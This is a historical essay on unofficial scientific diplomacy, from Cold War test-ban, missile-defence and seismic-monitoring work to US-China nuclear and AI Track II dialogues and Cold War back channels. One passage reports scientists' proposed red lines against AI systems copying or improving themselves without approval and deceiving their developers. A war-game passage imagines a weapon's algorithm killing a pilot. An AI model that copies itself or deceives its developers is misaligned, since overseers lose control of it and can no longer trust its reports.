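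Even then, Wiesner looked for a number that both leaders could defend. In the secret 1963 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he pointed out that 73% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the remote Kurile Islands and Kamchatka. He suggested 15 inspections over five years for the whole Soviet Union, plus 10 for the Kuriles alone, an average of five a year. Khrushchev could still say that the quota for the country as a whole was three a year, while yearly limits of four and three on the two quotas would let the Americans make up to seven inspections in a single year. Wiesner added that the sealed stations, the idea that had restarted the talks, would contribute "relatively little" and that Kennedy could accept the Soviet offer of three stations or drop them.

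Soviet negotiators also refused to discuss how inspections would work until the West accepted their quota, while the Americans would not agree on a quota until they knew how inspections would work. Senator Humphrey told other delegations that the Senate would reject a treaty with only three inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, wanted to keep testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) adds that Khrushchev feared inspectors would discover how weak the Soviet Union was.

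The misunderstanding therefore made a compromise at five or six inspections politically harder for Khrushchev, and it damaged American credibility with the neutral countries in Geneva. But a treaty with five inspections would still have had to get past the Senate and the Joint Chiefs, and Khrushchev feared inspectors. These obstacles probably did more to prevent a full ban than anything Wiesner told Fedorov.

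### Missile defence

In the 1960s scientists from both countries also discussed defences against ballistic missiles, partly through the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, an offshoot of Pugwash. They had to explain why a defensive weapon could be dangerous. Suppose a country believes that deterring an attack requires 200 of its warheads to get through. If its rival builds a defence that can stop 100, the country can add another 100. The rival has paid for a defence and is no safer, and if the defence fails in a war, 300 warheads will arrive instead of 200.

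Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published the technical case against missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They described how an attacker could use decoys, scatter metal strips to confuse radar, or blind it by exploding a warhead at high altitude. Senators and Soviet engineers could both read the article and check it for mistakes. In a private meeting, an American could ask why Soviet officials wanted a defence and try to answer their specific concerns.

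In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences. Millionshchikov's draft report to the academy, written that September, listed the treaty among six agreements that had grown out of Pugwash proposals. He belonged to the Pugwash movement, so he had a reason to overstate its influence. A newsletter from Pugwash (1964) had similarly claimed there was "little doubt" that one of its conferences had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal at the United Nations to keep a minimum deterrent during disarmament.

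Evangelista lists other reasons the treaty suited both governments: rough equality between their nuclear forces, the cost of the arms race and, in the United States, popular pressure for restraint. Officials bargained over the details, partly through a secret channel between leaders. The private talks may well have helped Soviet officials accept the argument against defences, but those officials could also have learned it from published articles or their own engineers. Millionshchikov's list doesn't show which of these sources changed their minds.

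The argument returned in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan proposed a space-based defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). This time some of the participants published a more detailed account, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). It describes how the physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which asked American scientists in an open letter whether they still opposed missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened, and the two groups then began visiting each other. Roald Sagdeev led studies that advised the Soviet government to use cheaper countermeasures instead of building its own version of SDI.

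The Americans also explained their country's politics. Soviet officials were saying that disarmament was impossible if SDI went ahead. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, suggested that they reverse the argument, because SDI would lose its political support in the United States if both sides disarmed. The Soviet government's own reviews had already found serious weaknesses in space-based defences, so Stone and his colleagues were reinforcing doubts that Soviet experts had raised.

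### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but Reagan refused to join him. Velikhov, who had become a close adviser to Gorbachev, wanted to show that scientists could monitor a shared moratorium. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, he proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect explosions. The American physicist Frank von Hippel offered to look for Western partners.

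Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, he proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences run joint seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov had said in Copenhagen that nobody's permission was necessary, but he spent the weekend getting his government's approval before signing.

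American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up three stations near the Semipalatinsk test site. They put the permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep to escape surface noise, and chose instruments that could record high frequencies, where a small explosion can be visible even when an earthquake hides it at lower frequencies. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, for example, a distant earthquake was the main signal between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan of only half a kiloton was visible between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

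The project also dealt with a weakness in the 1959 talks, when American experts had assumed that Soviet rock carried seismic waves the way Nevada's did. The joint team set off chemical explosions near the test sites and measured how well the rock carried the waves.

The Reagan administration issued the permits to export the seismometers and use federal land in Nevada, but it did not sponsor any of this work. The NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, used his connections in the administration to speed up the permits. Soviet seismologists did not get to Nevada until two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

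von Hippel and colleagues write that this openness had a "dramatic impact" in the House of Representatives. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union also held back. It passed the House in August 1986, too soon for the new stations to have proved much technically. Their presence may still have persuaded members that Moscow would accept foreign monitors, which it had resisted for decades.

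Supporters needed another six years to win enough votes in the Senate. The law that passed in 1992 temporarily stopped American testing and required negotiations on a full ban. The Soviet Union had broken up in the meantime, so the seismic project was not the only reason the law passed.

Velikhov used visits to test other disputed claims. In 1987 he brought members of Congress and journalists to Kazakhstan and then to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the US government said broke the ABM Treaty. The visitors found that the radar's wavelength was too long for directing a missile defence and that it was meant for early warning. But it still broke the treaty, which allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later.

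### A warhead on the Slava

In arms talks in the late 1980s, the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles carried on ships. American negotiators objected that nobody could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without an intrusive inspection. Sagdeev wanted to find out how far away a radiation detector could pick up a warhead.

Cochran and Velikhov agreed in 1988 to try detecting a nuclear warhead on a ship. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov borrowed the cruiser Slava, the flagship of the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, for one day. On 5 July 1989 its crew loaded a nuclear-armed cruise missile into a launcher, and a helicopter flew past with a Soviet neutron detector. Warheads contain a small amount of plutonium-240, which releases neutrons when its atoms split spontaneously. The detector registered these neutrons from up to 70 metres away. On the ship, American and Soviet scientists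 measured the warhead's gamma rays with separate instruments.

The experiment weakened the claim that outsiders could learn nothing without opening the missile. It showed less about whether they could police a treaty, because the scientists knew where the warhead was, the crew was cooperating, and the helicopter had to come very close. A navy trying to hide a missile might have shielded it. Von Hippel and colleagues don't say the experiment led to any limit on naval cruise missiles.

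Afterwards Velikhov took the Americans to the closed city of Ozersk to show them that the Soviet Union was starting to shut down its plutonium reactors. The three physicists trace the 1994 agreement to stop making plutonium for weapons to this visit. The group also toured a laser site that a Pentagon publication had described as part of a secret Soviet SDI, and found only low-powered lasers.

It is easier to trace how an idea from a 1991 workshop became policy. Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy that Moscow dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. He published the proposal in *The New York Times*, and American officials and senators took it up. The deal eventually used 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads and earned Moscow about $17 billion. Both governments had strong reasons to agree,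 since Moscow needed money and Washington feared that the uranium might reach the black market, but Neff's proposal gave them a way to address both problems.

### Scientists, leaders and national interests

Scientists may have had unusual influence over nuclear policy because no leader had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that leaders instead relied on theories and models, which a community of American experts developed and spread abroad. The experts belonged to several factions but agreed enough to oppose common rivals. Adler uses this history to challenge structural realism, the theory that states act mainly according to the balance of power between them.

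Evangelista studied the Soviet side through archives and interviews. In *Unarmed forces*, he concludes that foreign scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial part in encouraging moderate Soviet policies, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He had expected more from the archives, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's notes on a conversation with him, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994).

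His explanation depends on how the Soviet state worked. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that after the political changes of 1989, these groups could campaign more freely but had less success changing policy. The seismic project illustrates the difference between a centralised state and a divided one. Velikhov got approval in Moscow over a weekend, while American supporters of a moratorium spent six years trying to win over the Senate.

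Some accounts credit leaders and the strategic interests their governments already had. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev needed cheaper military policies and better relations with the West to carry out his domestic programme, so he and his allies promoted ideas about security that served it. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) describes a more popular view, that Reagan's hard line was vital to the Soviet collapse, and rejects it as "conservative mythology". On the 1963 treaty, Burr and Montford emphasise Kennedy's wish to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, especially to China, and the secret messages between leaders that helped revive the talks.

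The order of events supports some of this. Gorbachev stopped testing before Velikhov spoke in Copenhagen, so the joint seismic project could not have caused the moratorium. But the project did shape how Gorbachev showed that outsiders could verify the moratorium. Soviet interests better explain why he wanted cheaper security than why foreign seismologists were drilling near his test site. Scientists seem to have had the most influence over choices like this one, where a leader already wanted restraint but had several ways to pursue it.

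Most of the detailed evidence for the 1986 and 1989 projects comes from people who ran them. They can describe who met whom and what the instruments recorded, but they are less able to say what Gorbachev would have done without the projects.

Evangelista has asked whether scientists could play the same part between the United States and China. He notes that contacts between these two societies are much more extensive than those between American and Soviet society were, which makes meetings between arms control scientists less special. He also questions whether Chinese scientists have the same access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow their advice if other parts of the security establishment objected.

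## Unofficial contacts between American and Chinese experts

American and Chinese weapons scientists began talking about arms control in 1988, when the Americans had already been holding such talks with Soviet scientists for several years. American and Chinese experts began a regular dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In both dialogues, the Chinese participants were less independent of their government than the Americans were of theirs, and participants have found it hard to show what their meetings changed.

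### The nuclear talks of 1988

The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that also advises the American government, set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. Its chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, had worked on the wartime atomic bomb and was advising China on a particle collider in Beijing. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) draws on Panofsky's diary to show how he used his visits to discuss nuclear weapons with China, which was still outside the main arms control agreements.

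On 23 May 1988 Panofsky met about 30 Chinese scientists and defence analysts. The only other American was a student taking notes. Panofsky had called the guest list "somewhat frightening" because several people on it worked on nuclear weapons, among them the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. They asked him who paid for his committee, and he said private foundations did. When they asked whether governments took its advice, he said he couldn't be certain. He told them that the committee's talks with Soviet scientists produced no communiqués, joint statements or public reports, but that the committee kept officials in Washington fully informed.

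One Chinese participant said that China had no private organisation that could pay for such talks, and that scientists who took government money for them could hardly claim to speak independently. Panofsky answered that the Soviet scientists were in the same position, and that informal discussions were still useful if each side could brief its government.

The decision was up to Zhu Guangya, a leader of the Chinese nuclear weapons programme, who had stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist and a friend of both men, arranged a lunch the next day. Zhu mentioned the "political sensitivity" of the idea and promised to do his best. He then had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

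The first formal meeting took place in Beijing that October, with six Chinese experts. Every night they reported to Zhu, who suggested what they should ask and what opinions they should express. This became known only through articles published after his death in 2011. Several Chinese participants told the Americans privately that Beijing had softened its conditions for joining arms control talks. Because Zhu was supervising the discussions, this hint was unlikely to be just one scientist's opinion.

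The two sides also exchanged technical arguments. Hu Side, a Chinese weapons scientist, argued that a ban on tests above 10 kilotons would have little value because a country could still improve the most difficult part of a modern nuclear weapon. That part is the first stage, the fission bomb that sets off the rest, and its yield is usually below 10 kilotons. Hu wanted the superpowers to cut their tests to one to three a year instead. The American weapons designers in the room could judge his argument from their own experience, so neither side had to describe a particular bomb.

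### What the nuclear talks changed

After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, the academy suspended its exchanges with China. The talks resumed in California in October 1991, with Zhu leading a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, whose members were all government employees. Zhu, who had spent his career making nuclear weapons, said there that people had exaggerated their military significance.

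China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Richard Garwin, a physicist who served on Panofsky's committee, counts the 1996 signature among the talks' achievements. Panofsky claimed only that the committee's account of the costs and benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions had probably helped persuade Beijing to stop insisting on a right to use them. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had resisted that argument, later changed his mind, but he said that he had come to see for himself that the explosions would cause unacceptable pollution, and that Panofsky had not persuaded him. Most of the Chinese archives are closed, so Wang could not establish whether Panofsky's view or He Zuoxiu's affected policy.

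Zhu and his colleagues also had a less idealistic reason to follow arms control. In 1986 they expected the United States to propose a complete test ban, and they persuaded their government to speed up its underground tests first. They did the same in 1992. China carried out the last test of the second series on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium within hours. The 1986 decision came before Panofsky's talks, and there is no evidence that the talks caused the 1992 decision. Still, a government that learns a limit is coming may hurry to finish its work, as the three nuclear powers did before the 1958 moratorium.

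The effect on Chinese expertise is easier to trace. Before the California meeting, Zhu expanded the staff working on arms control and made arms control physics a new field of study with its own students. In 2008, 20 years after their first meeting, the two groups published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms.

### The laboratories and the Cox Report

The academy's talks also led to the first meeting between specialists from the two countries' nuclear laboratories, which helped start the US-China Lab-to-Lab Program. In the program's main project, in the late 1990s, American weapons laboratories supplied sensors, computers and software, and worked with Chinese institutions to demonstrate how to guard and track nuclear material. The aim was to make it harder to steal or divert material from Chinese facilities.

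The programme ended in 1999 amid accusations of espionage. That May, a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, published a report alleging that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. Much of the public suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

The evidence supported part of the accusation. American intelligence agencies had reviewed the damage in April and concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, which had probably accelerated its programme. But they didn't know whether China had acquired any blueprints, or how much it had learned from spying rather than from publications, contacts with foreign scientists or its own research. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data,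 and the judge apologised for the conditions of his detention before trial. None of these findings linked a stolen design to the joint work on nuclear material.

The programme was still an easy target. The organisers of any exchange have trouble clearing themselves if investigators list contact with scientists as one possible source of a leak and can't say how much came from it. A detailed public record of what the laboratories had shared, and who had approved it, might have helped them. The argument went on for decades. Wang reports that in 2017 China wanted the United States to apologise for the Cox Report, and to acknowledge that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial", before it would agree to broader work on nuclear arms control. Congress refused. The two countries did manage one practical project that year, removing enriched nuclear fuel from Ghana.

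The academy's own talks survived and were still going 30 years after they began. They were probably easier to defend because the scientists mostly exchanged arguments, whereas the laboratories had exchanged equipment.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Its leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, according to the South China Morning Post. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the dialogue, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The teams met in third countries,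 and by video during the pandemic.

Like the nuclear scientists, the participants soon found that they needed a glossary. In September 2023, a working group went through 25 terms that both sides had proposed, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). The first set of definitions came out in August 2024. At the dialogue's 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms about AI risks and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

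Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that American and Chinese experts each wrote their own definitions. The project set out to show differences, so calling the result a shared glossary, as an American participant did to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, can mislead. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told the newspaper that comparing definitions let the teams "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". An official who knows that the other side uses a word differently can at least avoid signing a sentence that the two sides would interpret in different ways.

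The work was slow. The teams added ten terms in the 17 months after August 2024, whereas the two presidents met three times in about six months in 2026. When the governments took up AI again that autumn, their officials had still not agreed on what counted as a serious loss of control. Seven years of unofficial work had given them material for a definition, which only officials could adopt.

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, defended it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies", so they depend on outsiders to explore where the two countries' policies might overlap. He argued that this is safe for governments because they keep "total deniability" and can walk away from whatever the experts come up with. His colleague Ryan Hass added that progress had been "very jagged",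 with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. Deniability also has a drawback for the participants, because an official can use an idea from a Track II meeting without admitting where he got it.

### Planning for accidents with weapons

A separate series of meetings, which began covering AI around 2018, focused on military accidents. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the May 2024 session, held at the same time as the two governments' first official AI talks.

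In one exercise, the participants imagined two countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon from one hits a plane from the other and kills the pilot. The first country says the algorithm made a mistake and nobody ordered the attack. The participants quickly agreed that no one would believe this in a tense relationship. A government could make such an excuse credible only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on letting others see how its systems behave. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that the exercise was "a big eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss general principles.

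The group moved on to more practical work on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and guidelines for testing military AI. The guidelines included standards for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so the group looked for ways to assure each side that the other would find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed.

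Jack Shanahan, the retired general who later spoke to NPR, said the two sides had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. Some exchanges were unpleasant. A Chinese participant once suggested that a 75% safety level would be enough, and asked whether that meant "One dead American?" The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

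The American team met Pentagon officials before it left for Thailand and planned to report back afterwards. The former official also assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, and didn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence might reach decision-makers sooner. That attitude is reasonable when the subject is a proposed safety standard, but it would be reckless when the subject is what an unreleased model can do. Participants therefore need to know before they arrive which kind of information they have.

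### Private talks with public results

Panofsky told the Chinese scientists that his committee's discussions "must not influence public opinion". Some organizers of AI dialogues have chosen differently.

The Safe AI Forum convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from China, the West and elsewhere discuss mainly technical questions and publish statements under their own names. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed several red lines for AI systems. These included copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving their developers. In Venice that September, participants asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to support research on verification.

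Anyone can read and criticise these statements, and they show that prominent Chinese scientists were willing to endorse such limits in public. They settle less than their wording suggests, because two scientists can both sign a sentence against deception and still disagree about which test would reveal it, and neither can commit a company or a government to it.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from its eighth meeting on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials, academics and people from industry talked off the record for four days about semiconductors, AI, mobile networks and better communication between the governments. They then published recommendations and the names of the delegates. The Acheson-Lilienthal board worked in much the same way in 1946. The drawback of publishing an agreed text is that participants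 have to spend some of their time bargaining over it, and Samm Sacks told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't have to do this.

Serving officials join some of the meetings. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation, in August 2026 for the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, whose agenda included AI and trade.

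Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing before the September 2026 summit. An earlier count, which also included Track 1.5 meetings, came to eight since 2022, and only two of those focused on the safety and governance of frontier models. The number of meetings has probably grown, but both counts include dialogues with Europeans, and neither measures whether officials learned anything from the meetings.

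### Did Track II make the 2024 nuclear statement possible?

Shanahan told NPR that the 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons "was only possible" because of these meetings.

The timing fits, since experts had been meeting for at least five years and in May 2024 Shanahan named AI in nuclear command as one of the subjects that made unofficial talks worth holding. His group also briefed the Pentagon, so what was discussed at the meetings could reach the American government. An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting made a similar claim about the two presidents' 2023 summit. The participant told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's results without Track II, because officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders.

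Both witnesses took part in the talks they praise. Nobody has published stronger evidence, such as an internal memorandum that credits a Track II paper, a draft by the experts with wording close to the leaders' statement, or testimony from a Chinese official who changed their position.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, offer a simpler explanation. They argue that each government already favored the restraint for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated when and where to announce it without making either's policy depend on the other's. The United States had committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. Officials were also discussing the subject. Kimmel writes that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

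If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, the unofficial talks weren't necessary for the policy, but they may still have helped with the announcement. A Chinese official who had heard from his own experts what the Americans meant by "human control" would have had less reason to suspect a trap in the wording. This claim is more modest than Shanahan's and fits the evidence better.

Sarah Beran's account of floating ideas for new military talks through Track II is more convincing because she was in government at the time. China had cut off the military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and Biden and Xi agreed to resume them in November 2023. Beran told NPR how officials used the unofficial channel, but she didn't say they would have failed without it. She had a professional interest too, since she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China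 Relations, which runs several such dialogues.

### A request in Singapore

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. The project, Glasswing, later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries and included no Chinese institutions.

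At a meeting in Singapore that month, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos and was refused. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down the request. The White House learned of the exchange, and newspapers then reported it.

The request was defensible because Chinese banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, and criminals who found the flaws first could attack either. But attackers could use the same model to find flaws, and access would have shown Beijing how far American capabilities had advanced. The Americans could not tell from the request alone whether defense was its main purpose, or whether the Chinese government was behind it. Wiesner and Fedorov had a similar problem in 1962, when a private hint about inspections was taken as an American offer.

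The news reached the White House, which was not unusual. Panofsky kept Washington informed about his meetings, and the Thailand group briefed the Pentagon. But people will ask safer questions if they expect to read about them in a newspaper. A Chinese expert might now hesitate to admit that his country feels vulnerable, although the Americans would find that admission very useful.

The fear behind the request seems to have been real. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August Beijing was promoting open AI in public while privately worrying about a closed American model it couldn't get. MacCarthy and Schonander call the April announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. Mythos thus gave the two governments a reason to talk about AI, but it made Chinese access to American models almost impossible to raise. Paul Triolo,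 an analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

### Restrictions on travel and exchange

Governments had long limited what these experts could do. In 1946 the Chinese government of the time sent Zhu to the United States to learn how to make atomic bombs. American security rules prevented this, so he took a doctorate in nuclear physics instead. When he later ran the Chinese side of the arms control talks, he turned down money from foreign foundations, perhaps because of his official position.

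With AI, the American limits apply mostly to the technology. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. The government soon lifted the order for Fable, but in July it was still limiting the latest version of Mythos to approved American users. Under those rules Anthropic could not have granted the Singapore request. An American expert could still describe such a model to a Chinese colleague, but the colleague would have to take the description on trust.

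The Chinese limits apply more to people. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress. Americans have had less trouble visiting China. Sacks told NPR that she had attended several "very substantive" Track II meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Organisers can also hold meetings in places such as Munich, Thailand or Singapore, so that neither side has to visit the other's country, though a Chinese engineer may still need permission to go.

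Restrictions like these could change who comes to the meetings. A retired diplomat or a professor of international relations can usually travel more freely than an engineer who trains frontier models. If the engineers don't attend, the other participants can compare policies and definitions, but they are less able to judge whether a claim about a model is true. Panofsky's 1988 talks included bomb designers from both sides, so Hu could make a technical argument and expect the Americans to follow it.

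### What former officials expect

Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in Track II dialogues or AI safety which AI subjects the governments could usefully discuss. The former officials had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Both groups rated 12 topics from 1 to 5, first for the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress and then for the topic's importance in reducing serious risks.

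Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks. These were nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached some agreement, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. A Chinese institution might have wanted Mythos for a similar defensive purpose, though the two governments could work on such repairs without sharing the model. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

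When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, four topics ranked highest: AI helping people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The first three involve threats that specialists can discuss in technical terms and that neither government wants.

The former officials had reasons for their pessimism. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A 2015 agreement against hacking to steal commercial secrets didn't last. People who have lived through such failures may underrate a new opening, while Track II participants may overrate one because they give up their time to these meetings.

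The survey can't show which group judged better. Kimmel found all 13 people through professional contacts and referrals, and they aren't a representative sample of either profession. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, so small differences between topics mean little. The former officials were also all American. Chinese officials might have picked other topics, and the two governments can only make progress on topics both are willing to discuss.

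## Secret channels between leaders

Unlike an expert at an unofficial meeting, a negotiator in a back channel can make an offer his leader has already approved. He doesn't have to clear every sentence with several departments first, and both governments can deny that the conversation happened if it fails.

A leader who negotiates this way also loses some protection against mistakes. Weapons experts can't check a draft they don't know about, and allies can't object to a proposal until the rival already has it. The two speakers may keep separate notes, leaving no agreed record if their governments later disagree about what they meant.

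### Stassen's informal memorandum

In 1957 the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union were discussing disarmament in a United Nations subcommittee in London. Harold Stassen, the American delegate, was also Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, a post nicknamed "secretary of peace". He wanted to make progress through compromise, while Dulles, the secretary of state, favoured an "all or nothing approach", according to *The Secretary of State versus the Secretary of Peace* (2006). Stassen's private talks with the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, bypassed several allied leaders, though they weren't a back channel in the strict sense because Stassen was an official negotiator.

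Eisenhower approved a new American position on 25 May. Four days later Stassen described it in general terms to the council of NATO, the Western military alliance, which planned to continue the discussion the following week. On 31 May, without waiting for that discussion, he read Zorin a paper with 35 points and gave him a copy. In Stassen's *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, the United States offered to consider a ten-month halt to nuclear tests if the Soviet Union would consider ending the production of nuclear material for weapons in 1959. The paper also covered troop cuts and inspection zones that would include part of Europe, if the countries there agreed.

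The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, found out on 1 June. In a letter to Eisenhower, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on his reaction, he complained that nobody had told him in advance. He also feared the production ban would stop Britain from building the nuclear force it was "just beginning to acquire", while the two great nuclear powers kept theirs.

The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, heard about the paper from the French. O'Shaughnessy, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, reported that Adenauer called it a complete sell-out and thought it offered to give away every American base. Stassen had told Zorin only that the two sides might examine the number of air bases, and that any cut abroad would need the host country's consent. Adenauer was relying on a summary, and might have been calmer if he had seen the text first.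 He also had an election coming and feared looking duped by the Americans.

Stassen had a reasonable case for talking to Zorin. In his *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1957), he pointed out that newspapers were already reporting American discussions with Adenauer about the new position, and that further silence might have wrecked the talks with the Soviet delegation. He had handed over a written copy to prevent translation mistakes. In the Eisenhower Library's *Mr. Harold Stassen* (1977), he recalled that officials from the State and Defense Departments, the atomic energy agency and the intelligence services had attended the session.

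Stassen's account of consulting the allies is weaker. On 2 June he said he had consulted the British, French and Canadians on "the outlines" of the new position. In his later *Letter From the President's Special Assistant*, he said he had consulted them on "all points". Time reported that he had promised to consult the allies before making any specific proposals to the Russians. If they heard only the outlines, they had no chance to object to particular sentences.

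In a *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1957), sent on 4 June, Dulles told Stassen that the memorandum had exceeded his authority "both as to substance and procedure". The next day Dulles telephoned Macmillan to say that Stassen had instructions to get the memorandum back or make clear that it wasn't an authorised statement. According to a second *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian, Dulles added that the Americans had cleared the parts Macmillan disliked with Duncan Sandys, Britain's defence minister. Poor communication within the British government may therefore have caused some of the trouble.

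The alliance recovered quickly. Eisenhower's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1957) shows that by 26 June Britain had agreed to help present the proposals, and Eisenhower had reaffirmed an earlier understanding about Britain's nuclear programme. The private talks also produced a Soviet concession. On 7 June the Soviet Union agreed to accept inspection stations on its territory to monitor a halt in testing, according to a paper in Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. But allied approval didn't make the proposals more acceptable to Moscow. At the end of August Zorin sharply attacked the joint Western plan, as N.Z. Press Association's *"Show-Down" Likely At Arms Talks* reported, and the London talks ended soon afterwards without an agreement.

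The episode did more lasting harm to Stassen. In September, Dulles warned Eisenhower in his *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President* that seeking an agreement through bilateral talks would "dangerously breach" relations with the allies. Stassen had to resign, although American policy later moved towards his approach.

### Kissinger and Dobrynin

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969 and soon reached a deadlock. The Soviet side wanted a treaty on missile defences alone, but President Richard Nixon also wanted to limit offensive missiles, because the Soviet Union was building them quickly. On 9 January 1971 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, proposed a compromise to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. The United States would accept a treaty on defences if the Soviet Union stopped starting new land-based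 missiles until the two sides had formally agreed on offensive limits.

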